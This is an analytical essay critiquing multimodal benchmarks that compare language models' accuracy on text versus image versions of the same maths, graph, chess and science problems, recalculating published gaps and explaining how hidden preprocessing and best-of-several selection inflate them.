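The even-or-odd task is better balanced. A function is *even* if *f*(−*x*) = *f*(*x*), which makes its graph symmetrical about the vertical axis. It is *odd* if *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*), which means that the graph looks the same after half a turn about the origin. One printed example is

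$$f(x) = \frac{-21.76 + x^2 - 3x^5 + 7x^6}{11.34 + 3x^2 + 4x^4 + 2x^6}$$

Someone with the formula can tell from the exponents that the function is neither even nor odd, because the denominator has only even powers and the numerator has both even and odd ones.

The plot also contains enough information to show that the function is not symmetrical. Substituting 2 and −2 gives *f*(2) ≈ 1.55 and *f*(−2) ≈ 2.44. The curve runs from about −1.9 to 3.6, so at these points the two sides differ by about a sixth of its height. GPT-4 answered that the plot was symmetrical and that every point on the right had a matching point at the same height on the left. Fu and colleagues describe the asymmetry as "nuanced", but a careful viewer would probably see a difference of this size, so the error is fair evidence against the model's vision.

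A small change to the formula would make the problem unfair. If the coefficient were −0.003 instead of −3, a reader of the text could still get the same answer from the exponents with the same effort. But the two sides of the curve would differ by at most 0.0009, about a seventh of a pixel on a curve 900 pixels tall, which no reader of the plot could detect. Fu and colleagues avoided such cases by filtering the plots by hand. A benchmark that generates its plots automatically has to set a minimum visible difference.

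In the convex-or-concave task, a model must decide whether a curve bends upwards (convex) or downwards (concave). GPT-4 Turbo instead did better from the plots, scoring 74.8% against 65.6% from LaTeX, while Claude 3 scored 49.6% from the plots and 91.4% from LaTeX. Fu and colleagues built each convex function by adding convex terms, such as exp *x* and −log *x*, and each concave function by adding the negatives of such terms. The formula therefore splits the problem into simpler ones, one for each term, that all have the same answer.

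One of Claude 3's answers shows that a correct result from the text need not involve correct reasoning. For positive *x*, the function was

$$f(x) = 0.31x - 1.73\log x + 1.13|x| - 0.63$$

Claude 3 called the logarithmic term concave, reasoned that the |*x*| term would outweigh it for large *x*, and concluded that the function was convex. The conclusion is right, but the reasoning is wrong because the logarithmic term, −1.73 log *x*, is convex. When *x* is positive, |*x*| equals *x* and has no curvature, so the function is convex entirely because of the logarithmic term. Fu and colleagues nevertheless present the answer as an example of correct reasoning. Accuracy on the text version can overstate how well a model reasons, and the measured gap between text and image accuracy will then be too large.

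### Graphs: a drawing that must have a crossing

A maximum-flow problem asks how much can flow from one node, the source, to another, the sink. The example that Fu and colleagues print has five nodes, numbered 0 to 4, with node 0 as the source and node 4 as the sink:

```
     0  1  2  3  4
0    0  7  4  3  2
1    0  0  0  0  7
2    0  6  0  0  4
3    0  5  6  0  6
4    0  0  0  0  0
```

Ten entries are above zero, and they connect every node to every other node. This is the complete graph on five nodes, and nobody can draw it without a crossing, even with curved lines.

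The proof uses Euler's formula. If a connected graph with *n* nodes and *m* edges is drawn without crossings, the lines divide the page into *f* regions, counting the outside as one, and

$$n - m + f = 2$$

A drawing of five nodes and ten edges with no crossings would have seven regions. Each region needs at least three edges around it, and each edge borders at most two regions, so three times the number of regions can be at most twice the number of edges. Here that would require 21 to be at most 20, so any drawing must have a crossing. If the nodes sit at the corners of a regular pentagon and the edges are straight, there are five crossings.

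In the matrix, an edge's row gives its start, its column gives its end, and the entry gives its capacity. A reader of the drawing has to work these out by following ten lines past the crossings, checking the arrowhead on each line, and deciding which of ten capacities belongs to which line. By the earlier count of 2*mn* comparisons, a simple program would need 100 to match the lines to the circles and another 100 to match the capacities to the lines.

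A reader of the matrix gets the source and sink as node numbers, but a reader of the drawing also has to find their circles by colour. According to the dataset description by Fu and colleagues, each has its own colour in the drawing, and the data record these colours for every problem.

The printed problem is also easier to solve from the matrix than it looks. The capacities leaving the source are 7, 4, 3 and 2, so at most 16 units can leave it. All 16 can reach the sink: 7 through node 1, 4 through node 2, 3 through node 3, and 2 directly. The answer is therefore 16, the sum of the matrix's first row. This shortcut doesn't work for every graph, but here the four numbers it needs are side by side in the matrix and on four different lines in the drawing.

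Given these differences, models should score much higher with the matrix than with the drawing. Claude 3 did, scoring 56.3% with the matrix and 12.5% with the drawing, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.8% and 36.7%. Hidden preprocessing makes a text easier for a model that can use what the text contains, and GPT-4 Turbo seems to have had trouble with matrices. Its score rose to 56.3% when the same kind of problem was presented as a story. Its scores on the two text versions differed by 23.5 points, more than the 19.6 points between the story and the drawing.

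Fu and colleagues also gave the models all the versions of a problem at once. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 65.6% on maximum flow, higher than with any single version. The gain may have come from combining the two text versions, the matrix and the story, so it doesn't show that the drawing helped. On connectivity, the model scored 83.6%, down from 95.1% with the story alone.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* tests ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on even-or-odd and maximum-flow problems. It treats the text and image versions of each problem as carrying the same information. Each model answered from one version and then from both. In the median case, adding the missing version changed 7.4% of the answers on the even-or-odd task and 34.4% on maximum flow. On the even-or-odd problems, the answer from both versions matched the text-based answer but not the image-based one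 17.9% of the time, and the reverse was true 0.9% of the time.

The study concludes that the text and image representations are equivalent, though models may not read them equally well. That is reasonable, but the results could be the same if one version took more work to solve than the other. The larger change on maximum flow would be expected if the drawing left more to be worked out. It could also arise because a maximum-flow problem has many possible answers and the even-or-odd task has only three, so two uncertain answers are less likely to agree on maximum flow.

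### Chess: the player who moved last

For the winner task, Fu and colleagues chose 257 Lichess games that lasted more than nine rounds and asked whether White won, Black won or neither did. The image shows only the final position, while the PGN version gives every move from the start. Many different games can end in the same position, so nobody can recover the moves from the image, and the two versions do not carry the same information.

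The final position can still be enough to identify the winner. The paper's appendix calls the task "Winner Identification from Checkmate", which suggests that every game with a winner ended in checkmate. If so, a reader of the image can look for a king in checkmate and answer that there was no winner if there isn't one. If some games ended because a player resigned or ran out of time, the board would not show who won those games.

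PGN also makes it much easier to work out who won. Checkmate ends the game, so whoever moved last won. If the record stops after White's half of a numbered move, White gave checkmate. The reader still has to tell checkmates from games without a winner, but doesn't have to reconstruct the position to choose between White and Black. FEN offers a similar shortcut because it records whose turn it is, and after checkmate it is the loser's turn.

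PGN may make even this unnecessary. In standard notation, `#` after a move marks checkmate, and a PGN file normally ends with the result, such as `1-0` for a White win. Neither the paper nor the dataset description by Fu and colleagues mentions removing these marks. If the results were still there, a strong model should score close to 100%, so GPT-4 Turbo's 85.7% is weak evidence that they are not. The score is less informative about the `#` signs, because a model might overlook them. Searching the 257 game records would show whether either mark is present.

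The scores fit the idea that models used the record of the game more than the position. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.7% with PGN, 50.4% with FEN and 54.3% with the image. If it had solved the task by examining the final position, PGN should have been the hardest text version, since it doesn't state that position. Another possible explanation is that the model was more familiar with PGN, as game records are common on the web. GPT-4 Turbo's score was 31.4 points higher with PGN than with the image, and 3.9 points lower with FEN than with the image.

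In the chess puzzles, where the task is to find the best first move, the text version can specify whose turn it is when the image version may not. One printed FEN contains the letter `w`, which means White is to move. The prompt for the image version of the same puzzle asks for the first move without specifying who plays it, so a solver has to guess unless the picture marks the turn. The omission can't have affected the results much, since no model scored above 4.5% on the puzzles in any version.

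### Science: descriptions written by a person

Fu and colleagues first had GPT-4 describe the science figures, but they dropped its descriptions because these often included reasoning and outside knowledge, which raised the scores of models that read them. One of the researchers then wrote new descriptions, aiming to add no reasoning or information beyond what the figures show. This removed the most obvious conclusions, but the printed examples still contain other kinds of preprocessing.

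In one chemistry question, a figure shows two containers of solution with coloured particles, and the reader has to say which solution is more concentrated. The text version states that both contain 40 mL of solvent, that Solution A has 8 blue particles, and that Solution B has 4, so the reader doesn't have to count the particles, which was most of the task. In a similar question, both containers have three green particles and the same volume of solvent. GPT-4 answered correctly from the text, but from the image it said that Solution A had more particles. The text version could not have revealed this weakness in counting because it gives the counts.

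Another question is how many chlorine atoms an organic molecule has. The image is a structural diagram, and the text gives the formula C8H7Cl. The text gives the answer almost directly, because the formula lists the count for each element and the reader only has to notice that `Cl` has no number after it, which means one atom. But the text contains less information than the image, because the formula omits how the atoms are connected. At least three molecules have this formula, differing only in where the chlorine is attached to a ring of carbon atoms, so a reader couldn't redraw the diagram from it.

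Whoever wrote the text version of a question about magnets had already decided which details were relevant. The text gives a distance of 1.5 inches between the magnets in one pair and 3 inches in the other, and the question is which pair has the stronger force. The text doesn't mention the magnets' sizes, which a reader of the image has to compare before relying on the distances. Fu and colleagues criticise Claude 3 for the same omission when they discuss IsoScratchPad, a method in which a model answers from its own description of an image. Claude 3 had recorded the distance between two magnets but not their sizes, which were needed for the answer in that problem. A writer can safely leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer, but has to solve part of the problem to know that it doesn't.

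In one electric circuit problem, the text states several kinds of information that a reader of the figure has to work out. The circuit has four switches, W, X, Y and Z, and a student must close the one that gives the largest current through a location Q. The text describes four main branches, each with one switch, and lists the resistors in series with each switch: 1 and 3 ohms with W, 5 ohms with X, 2 and 4 ohms with Y, and 7 ohms with Z. The branch totals are 4, 5, 6 and 7 ohms, so the student should close W. A reader of the figure has to trace the wires, group the components into branches and match the values to the resistors before adding the resistances.

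The same text simplifies the circuit and, strictly speaking, omits a fact that the question depends on, which is where Q is. A reader has to assume that the current from every branch passes through Q, while the diagram shows whether it does. Even a careful writer who is trying not to add any reasoning can simplify a circuit and omit a fact in this way.

### Recalculating the averages

The published overall gaps were 28.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the project's website, Fu and colleagues describe the gap as the difference between the best text version and the image. This choice favours text even if all the versions are equally hard, because it takes the highest of several text scores but has only one image score. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% on each of two text versions and one image version of 128 problems. If chance affects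 each score independently, the higher text score will exceed the image score by about 2.5 points on average.

The per-task scores show which text versions went into the averages. In the main table, the text scores for chess match the average for PGN, and those for graphs match the average for the stories. For science, the image scores are averages of physics and chemistry, but the text scores equal the physics scores alone. This appears to be a mistake, and correcting it makes the science gaps larger. Claude 3's overall gap fits a calculation that uses FEN for chess and includes both sciences.

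The next table shows the gaps in whole points, recalculated from the scores that Fu and colleagues published. The mathematics averages count every problem equally, which closely matches the published averages. The overall figures weight the four subjects equally, as the original ones do.

| Text–image gap | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, with PGN | 15 | 12 | 12 |
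| Chess, with FEN | 0 | −18 | 17 |
| Graphs, with stories | 15 | 7 | 35 |
| Graphs, with matrices | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Mathematics, with LaTeX | 30 | 38 | 44 |
| Mathematics, without breakpoints | 9 | 13 | 35 |
| Science, as published | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Science, physics and chemistry | 19 | 11 | 19 |
| All subjects, as published | 19 | 15 | 29 |
| All subjects, with FEN, matrices and both sciences | 13 | 8 | 26 |
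| The same, without breakpoints | 8 | 2 | 24 |

GPT-4 Turbo's overall gap falls by more than half and Gemini's nearly disappears, although every image score on the remaining tasks is unchanged. On graphs, GPT-4 Turbo's remaining 4-point gap amounts to 17 of 384 problems.

The smaller gaps are not necessarily correct. Gemini scored 8.1% on the winner task with FEN, far below the 33.3% expected from guessing, so it may have kept giving one answer that was rarely correct. Its negative gap in chess mainly shows that it could not use FEN. With PGN in place of FEN, its overall gap in the last row would be 9 points instead of 2. The matrix may also have been a poor format for GPT-4 Turbo. The recalculation still leaves some of the hidden preprocessing in place, since the matrices list the edges and the science descriptions give the counts.

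Claude 3's gap changes least. It is still 24 points in the last row, and it comes from a single release of the model. Much of the gap comes from two tasks on which Claude 3 did about as well from the image as it would have by guessing. It scored 53.1% on graph connectivity and 49.6% on convexity, where guessing earns 50%. Following lines in a random graph may be hard, but the convexity plots are mostly simple, smooth curves that Fu and colleagues chose because people can classify them at a glance.

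## How far does the gap move when the text says more or less?

GPT-4 Turbo's maximum-flow score in IsoBench changed by more than 20 points depending on whether the problem was written as a matrix or a story, but those two texts differ in several ways. Other researchers have varied the text more deliberately, removing or rewriting part of it while keeping the problem and its answer fixed, and measured how accuracy changed.

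### Taking a geometry text apart

In *MathVerse*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sorted the text of 2,612 high-school mathematics problems into three classes. *Descriptive information* is what anyone can see in the diagram, such as which shapes it contains. An *implicit property*, such as two lines being parallel, takes closer inspection to see. An *essential condition* is a measurement or formula that the original diagram does not show. In an invented problem, "D is a point on side BC of triangle ABC" would be descriptive information, "AD is perpendicular to BC" an implicit property, and "AD is 6 units long" an essential condition.

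Annotators then wrote six versions of every problem. The table shows the percentage of final answers that GPT-4V, an early vision model from OpenAI, and college students got right on a sample of 788 problems.

| Version | What the text contains besides the question | Diagram | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | All three classes | Original | 54.7 | 71.2 |
| Text-lite | Implicit properties, essential conditions | Original | 41.4 | 70.9 |
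| Vision-intensive | Essential conditions | Original | 34.9 | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | Implicit properties | Measurements added | 34.4 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | Nothing, and the question is in the image too | Measurements and remaining text added | 31.6 | 66.7 |
| Text-only | All three classes | None | 48.7 | 41.7 |

In *MathVerse*, deleting the descriptive information lowered GPT-4V's score by 13.3 points and the students' score by 0.3. The diagram still showed what the deleted sentences had described, so the sentences were redundant for the students, but GPT-4V had relied heavily on them. This is the paper's clearest measurement of hidden preprocessing.

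Also deleting the implicit properties lowered GPT-4V's score by another 6.5 points and the students' by 9.5. Zhang and colleagues argue that a capable reader can in theory get these properties from the diagram. But geometry students learn not to assume that two lines are parallel because they look parallel, so some problems may no longer have given enough information to determine the answer. The students' drop shows that the problems had become harder for everyone, so GPT-4V's drop can't simply be attributed to a failure of vision. Moving the measurements from the text-lite version into the diagram lowered GPT-4V's score by 7.0 points and the students' by only 2.6, so most of that loss probably reflects the model's trouble reading the diagram.

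Removing the diagram reversed the pattern, with the students losing 29.5 points and GPT-4V only 6.0. Zhang and colleagues say that the text alone often lacked information the students needed. But GPT-4, the text-only model, scored 46.5% from the same text, so many of the problems must have been solvable from it. Some students may instead have struggled to imagine the figure.

Whether text or image scored higher depended on which sentences the text included. GPT-4's score fell from 46.5% to 20.7% when the text left out the descriptive information and no diagram replaced it. GPT-4V scored 31.6% on the vision-only version, about 15 points below GPT-4 with the full text and about 11 points above GPT-4 with the shorter text. These are two different models, although they scored within about 2 points of each other on the full text. The shorter text is no fairer than the full one, since nobody can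 solve a problem about a figure that they can't see and the text doesn't describe.

Zhang and colleagues also report that some models scored higher without the diagram, Qwen-VL-Max by 5.1 points and InternLM-XComposer2 by 5.6. That score gives 70% of its weight to intermediate steps, as judged by GPT-4V, and 30% to the final answer. On final answers alone, the two models did worse without the diagram, by 1.8 and 5.8 points. The diagram may have lowered their overall scores by leading them into more faulty steps.

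### Newer models and shorter descriptions

*SpatialMath* (2026) reuses five of the six versions. *PhyX* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to physics. It pairs each image with the original textbook wording, a shorter wording that leaves out whatever the image duplicates, or only the question. On open-ended problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 49.0%, 45.8% and 24.1%, respectively, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.4%, 42.2% and 17.2%.

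The small first drop suggests that these models could get most of the duplicated facts from the image. Text-only models given a caption instead of the image lost between 0.6 and 5.4 points at the same step, so for the stronger models the image replaced the missing sentences about as well as a caption did. GPT-4V's loss in *MathVerse* was much larger, but the subjects and the deleted sentences differ, so the comparison can't show that newer models are better at reading images.

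Shen and colleagues take the overall decline as evidence that models depend too much on text, but the larger second drop is poor evidence for this. If the annotators had already removed everything the image duplicates, whatever they removed next was not in the image, so no reader could have recovered it from there. The physics students who took the test saw only the middle version, on which the three groups scored between 75.6% and 78.9%, so their results can't show how many of the bare questions were still solvable.

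The more recent *ChitraMiti* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 geometry problems in Bengali. Each model received the question with either the diagram or a written description. One shortened version of the description replaced every number with a placeholder, and another kept the numbers but left out the spatial relations. The table shows the text–image gap that each description would give, in percentage points.

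| Model | Accuracy from the diagram (%) | Gap with the full description | Gap without numbers | Gap without relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 2.1 | −7.8 | −10.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 28.7 | 5.3 | 0.9 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 13.8 | 3.7 | −6.3 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | −3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.8 | 4.4 | −5.0 | −6.4 |

Every model did better from the full description than from the diagram, and worse from the description without relations. Changing the description moved the gap by up to 12.4 points, while the largest gap with the full description was 5.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.9 points when the description left out the numbers, perhaps because many questions already contained the ones it needed.

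Reza and colleagues conclude that the full description can replace the diagram because adding the diagram to it changed accuracy by no more than 3.4 points. That inference is weak because a model that can't get a missing fact from the diagram gains nothing from seeing it, so the scores could match even if the description were incomplete. The description may also contain too much. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrote it from a list of 15 attributes, including side lengths that are "given or derivable". A derived length is a step of the solution, although the model's instructions also told it not to invent values that the diagram doesn't mark.

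These effects may be larger or smaller on other tests. The models were prompted for only the final answer and could write at most 64 tokens, so they had little room to work through a problem. The placeholders also made the text unlike anything in an ordinary geometry book. A model may do badly on such text because facts are missing, the wording is unfamiliar, or the shorter description makes the type of problem harder to recognise. One way to check would be to replace the deleted facts with irrelevant ones, written in ordinary sentences so that the length and style stay roughly the same.

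### Questions that need no picture

*ChitraMiti* did not include a condition with neither diagram nor description, so we don't know how many of its problems a model could answer from the question alone. When the question contains the necessary facts, the image version is largely another text version, and the measured gap shrinks even if the model ignores the image.

*MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 661 university-level problems, each with a figure. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, scored 40.9% with the figure and 50.5% from the text alone, which is higher than GPT-5's 45.4% with the figure. If these results are right, the text is enough to solve about half the problems, and the figures made Qwen3-VL worse. Most of the problems are in calculus, where the text often gives a formula for the curve in the figure. *A failure of Imagination* cites another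 study in which Qwen-3 models did better on mathematics problems given as text than on the same problems given as both text and image.

Two other results from Wang and colleagues make the 50.5% hard to interpret. The language-only version of Qwen3 scored about 24% on the same text, so the text's content can't explain why its vision-language counterpart did twice as well. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a far smaller model, scored 61.7% without the figures and 33.7% with them. Removing the figures is unlikely to explain how such a small model outperformed GPT-5 by 16 points on university mathematics. A difference in prompting or scoring seems more plausible, and it could have affected the larger model's score too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they explored few models outside the Qwen family.

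*SurgCheck* (2026), a test with questions about surgical images, gives better evidence that wording can replace an image. After training on the task, the model LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B scored 79.4 out of 100 on questions about the surgeon's action when it had the images and 72.6 when it didn't. On questions about which structure the instrument was acting on, removing the images lowered its score from 52.6 to 47.8. The model had probably learned which answers go with which wordings, so part of its score with the images came from the wording of the questions.

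Questions don't have to give this much away. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1.5% and 9.4% without the image, across five ways of phrasing each question. Testing models without the images is easy and gives a lower limit on how often the question text is enough to find the answer. It can't give an upper limit, because a model may fail on a question that a better solver could answer without the picture.

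### One graph in nine texts

Graphs let researchers change the text without removing any facts about the graph. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, wrote the same randomly generated graphs in nine ways and tested PaLM 62B, a text-only model from Google. Some of the texts used numbers for the nodes, and others used names and relationships, such as friendships between people. Two of the nine are easy to compare on a small graph. The edge list below comes from *CodeGraph* (2024), which reuses six of the encodings, and the neighbour list describes the same graph:

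```
Edge list:       (0, 1) (0, 2) (1, 2) (2, 3) (2, 4)

Neighbour list:  Node 0 is connected to nodes 1, 2.
                 Node 1 is connected to nodes 0, 2.
                 Node 2 is connected to nodes 0, 1, 3, 4.
                 Node 3 is connected to node 2.
                 Node 4 is connected to node 2.
```

To find which nodes are connected to node 2, a reader of the edge list has to check all five pairs, while a reader of the neighbour list can copy the answer from the third line. On questions of this kind, PaLM scored 19.8% from edge lists and 53.8% from neighbour lists. The average across the nine texts was 14.7%, and the lowest score was 4.0%, from texts about friendships.

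The friendship text shows that explicitness isn't the only cause of these differences. It lists the same connections one at a time, as the edge list does, but uses first names instead of numbers, and PaLM scored 15.8 points lower on it. The wording of the question also mattered. Fatemi and colleagues kept the graph description the same but asked a smaller model, PaLM 2 XXS, whether two people were friends instead of whether an edge joined them, and its score rose from 42.8% to 60.8%.

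A model can score high without using the graph. PaLM's best score at detecting cycles (routes that return to their starting point) was 82.0%, but about 82% of the graphs contained a cycle, so always answering "yes" would have done about as well.

The choice of text also made a difference for GPT-4o, a newer and stronger model than PaLM 62B. In *Exploring Graph Structure Comprehension Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhong and Mottin (2024) gave GPT-4o edge lists, neighbour lists and drawings of 500 graphs with 5 to 20 nodes. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, without worked examples.

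| Task | Edge list | Neighbour list | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an edge exists | 96.2 | 97.0 | 74.6 |
| Number of edges at a node | 75.8 | 84.4 | 55.8 |
| Number of nodes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Number of edges | 67.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Nodes connected to a given node | 76.8 | 89.4 | 35.8 |
| Whether there is a cycle | 96.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Number of triangles | 33.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
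| Shortest path | 69.0 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Average | 76.8 | 76.7 | 57.2 |

The gap for finding a node's neighbours is 41 points with the edge list and almost 54 with the neighbour list. For counting edges, it is 46 points with the edge list and 33 with the neighbour list. The reversal makes sense because the neighbour list includes every edge twice, so a reader has to count the connections and halve the total. A text format can therefore remove steps from one question and add steps to another.

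Drawings also vary in how clearly they convey information. In *Which Modality should I use*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2023) asked models to predict the missing label of one node in a citation network from the labels around it. GPT-4 read the graphs as text and GPT-4V as images. Text scored 4 points higher on each of three datasets, or about two answers out of 50. The text stated each node's label, while the images showed labels as colours, and GPT-4V sometimes declined to answer because it couldn't interpret the colours. On one dataset, PubMed, GPT-4V answered 79% correctly, declined 19% and was wrong about 2% of the time. GPT-4 answered 83% correctly from text, declined 8% and was wrong about 9% of the time. Image results improved when Das and colleagues enlarged the nodes and chose more distinct colours.

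### The best of several texts against one drawing

A researcher who tries several text encodings has to decide which score to compare with the image. Reporting the best one for each task seems reasonable, as it shows what the model can do with a suitable text. But it widens the gap even if text and images are equally good on average. Suppose that a model answers three kinds of graph question from three text encodings and one style of drawing, with these accuracies:

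| Task | Edge list | Matrix | Story | Drawing | Best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Edge count | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Shortest path | 50 | 50 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Each text encoding averages 60%, and so does the drawing, so the gap is zero for any encoding the researcher fixes in advance. Choosing the best text for each task raises the text average to 80%, a gap of 20 points. If there were three styles of drawing whose scores varied in the same way, choosing the best drawing for each task would also average 80%, and the gap would again be zero.

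The general rule is that an average of maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. If $a_{t,e}$ is the accuracy on task *t* with encoding *e*, and there are *k* tasks, then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t}\max_{e} a_{t,e} \;\ge\; \max_{e}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t} a_{t,e}$$

Picking the best encoding for each task gives a higher average than using any single encoding throughout, unless one encoding is best, or tied for best, on every task. In Zhong and Mottin's results, the two texts have almost identical averages, but the better text for each task averages 79.6%. Using that figure widens the gap between text and drawings from just under 20 points to just over 22, although the model and the drawings are the same.

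When there are more encodings, the gap can grow much more if it is measured against the best text instead of the average. On the task of finding a node's neighbours, PaLM averaged 14.7% over nine text encodings. A model that scored 14.7% from drawings would show no gap against that average, but a gap of 39 points against the best text.

Chance raises the best score further, as it can in IsoBench. If nine encodings all have a true accuracy of 50% and a researcher tests each on 500 problems, the highest score will be about 3.3 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. In practice, the errors would probably differ less from one another, because the encodings share the same problems.

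Selecting which scores to report can hide which version of a problem produced them. Zhong and Mottin compare their framework, which adds drawings to text, with specialised graph models, and report one score per task for the framework. Seven of those eight scores match text-only results for GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo in their detailed tables.

Averaging over encodings can also mislead, because a researcher can lower the average by adding texts that nobody would use. Choosing one text and one image style before testing prevents this, but the result then depends on that choice. In *MathSight*, the image style made little difference. GPT-5 scored between 40.9% and 45.4% on original figures, hand-drawn copies and photographs of printouts, and it got all three versions right or all three wrong for 82% of the problems.

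The choice mattered far more in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026). Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to report which cells of a grid were filled, from images that marked those cells with either text symbols or solid squares. The models scored 34.1 to 53.8 points higher with the symbols on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cells and false reports. Claude scored 83.4 with the symbols and about 30 with the squares. If Claude scored 90 on a text version, the gap between text and image would be about 7 points with the symbols and 60 with the squares.

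## Do established notations for chess, chemistry, music and graphs give equivalent pairs?

Researchers who use a field's established notation don't have to invent a text version of each problem, so they have fewer chances to favour text or images. For SEAM (August 2025), Tang and colleagues chose four fields in which people regularly move between a standard text notation and a standard kind of picture, and used existing software to convert one into the other. They argue that the text and image in each pair have the same meaning, so a difference in accuracy comes from the medium, not the task.

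### Sixteen tasks in four fields

Tang and colleagues required each field to have a standard notation in both text and images, and reliable conversion tools. A solver also had to be able to answer every question from either version alone. In each field, they started from the text and drew the picture with the tool's default settings.

| Field | Text | Tool that draws the image | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
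| Chess | FEN | python-chess | Find a piece that attacks two others, pick the legal move, solve a puzzle, evaluate a position |
| Chemistry | SMILES | RDKit | Count carbons, count hydrogens, calculate molecular weight, match a description |
| Music | ABC | Music21 | Count a given note, count bars, identify the form, find a dotted rhythm |
| Graphs | Adjacency matrix | NetworkX | Find a cycle, count paths, find a valid path, visit nodes level by level |

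Each task has 200 four-option questions, for a total of 3,200 questions. Tang and colleagues adjusted the wrong options so that the questions would be neither too easy nor too hard. In the chess evaluations, for example, the wrong values differ from the right one by steps of 300 centipawns, or about three pawns. The public dataset may not match the paper exactly, because the dataset description, *SEAM-Benchmark*, lists a shortest-path task where the paper lists a task on cycles.

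The 21 models were instructed to think step by step and answered from the text alone, from the image alone, and from both. The leaderboard has the same 21 models as the paper, and the project's code repository has no newer results, so all the scores are for models from August 2025 or earlier.

### Accuracy by field

The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the strongest models. The last column gives the text–image gap in percentage points, averaged over all 21 models.

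| Field | GPT-5: text | image | both | Claude Opus 4.1: text | image | both | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 79.4 | about 0 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 94.6 | 5.6 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 76.4 | 58.1 | 34.8 | 58.0 | 13.1 |
| Graphs | 79.1 | 68.4 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 93.6 | 19.4 |
| All | 80.4 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 81.4 | 9.5 |

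Eighteen of the 21 models scored higher overall on the text version. The other three are small open models that scored between 29% and 35% on both versions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The overall gap averages over large differences between fields. GPT-5 scored 3.6 points higher with chess boards than with FEN, although a difference of that size could be chance with 800 questions. Thirteen of the 21 models did better with the boards, but all five Claude models did better with FEN. On sheet music, no model scored above 41%.

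In chemistry, 19 of the 21 models Tang and colleagues tested scored higher from SMILES than from molecular diagrams, GPT-5 by 15 points. Their statement that models often do as well or slightly better from images in chess and chemistry is therefore true only of chess.

Adding the image to the text sometimes lowered scores, which suggests that models combine the two poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.5% from text alone, 56.0% from images alone and 51.4% from both.

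### How often the two answers agree

GPT-5 chose the same option for the text and the image 62.7% of the time on Tang and colleagues' measure of cross-modal agreement. To judge that figure, we need to know how often the answers would match if they were independent.

Suppose a model has accuracy *p* on both versions and answers them independently. It gets both right with probability *p*². It gets both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², and in a third of those cases it picks the same one of the three wrong options. The chance level of agreement is therefore

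$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{3}$$

If the accuracies on text and image differ, as they usually do, with values *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

$$pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{3}$$

For GPT-5, *p* is 0.804 and *q* is 0.632. By chance, the two answers would both be right 50.8% of the time and would be the same wrong answer 2.4% of the time, so they would match 53.2% of the time. The measured rate is 62.7%, which is 9.5 points higher.

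Tang and colleagues conclude that most models stay close to the chance level, and they say the apparently better alignment of larger models may simply reflect higher accuracy. But they plot agreement against each model's average accuracy, which includes questions answered with text and image together. GPT-5's average is 76.5%, which gives a chance level of 60.4%, only 2.3 points below its actual agreement. Answers to the combined input don't affect text–image agreement, so the separate text and image accuracies give a better baseline.

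| Agreement (%) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 62.7 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Chance level from the average accuracy | 60.4 | 57.0 | 34.3 |
| Chance level from the text and image accuracies | 53.2 | 50.2 | 33.9 |
| Highest possible | 82.8 | 75.1 | 92.8 |

The last row follows from the accuracy gap. A model that is right on 80.4% of the texts and 63.2% of the images must give different answers on at least 17.2% of the problems, so its agreement can be at most 82.8%. GPT-5's agreement is about a third of the way from chance to this maximum.

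Even the 9.5 points don't show that GPT-5 reasons in the same way about both versions. Some problems are easier than others in any medium, and a model tends to get the easy ones right in both versions. Suppose GPT-5 always solved half the problems in both versions. To keep its overall accuracies, it would have to score 60.8% from text and 26.4% from images on the other half. If its text and image answers to that half were independent, they would match 25.7% of the time, and overall agreement would be 62.8%, almost exactly the measured value. Real problems are unlikely to split so neatly, but shared difficulty could account for the whole excess.

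Tempting wrong options have a similar effect. The formula assumes that the three wrong options are equally attractive, but some of SEAM's graph questions include one designed to confuse. If GPT-5 chose the same wrong option whenever both answers were wrong, the chance level would rise from 53.2% to 58.0%.

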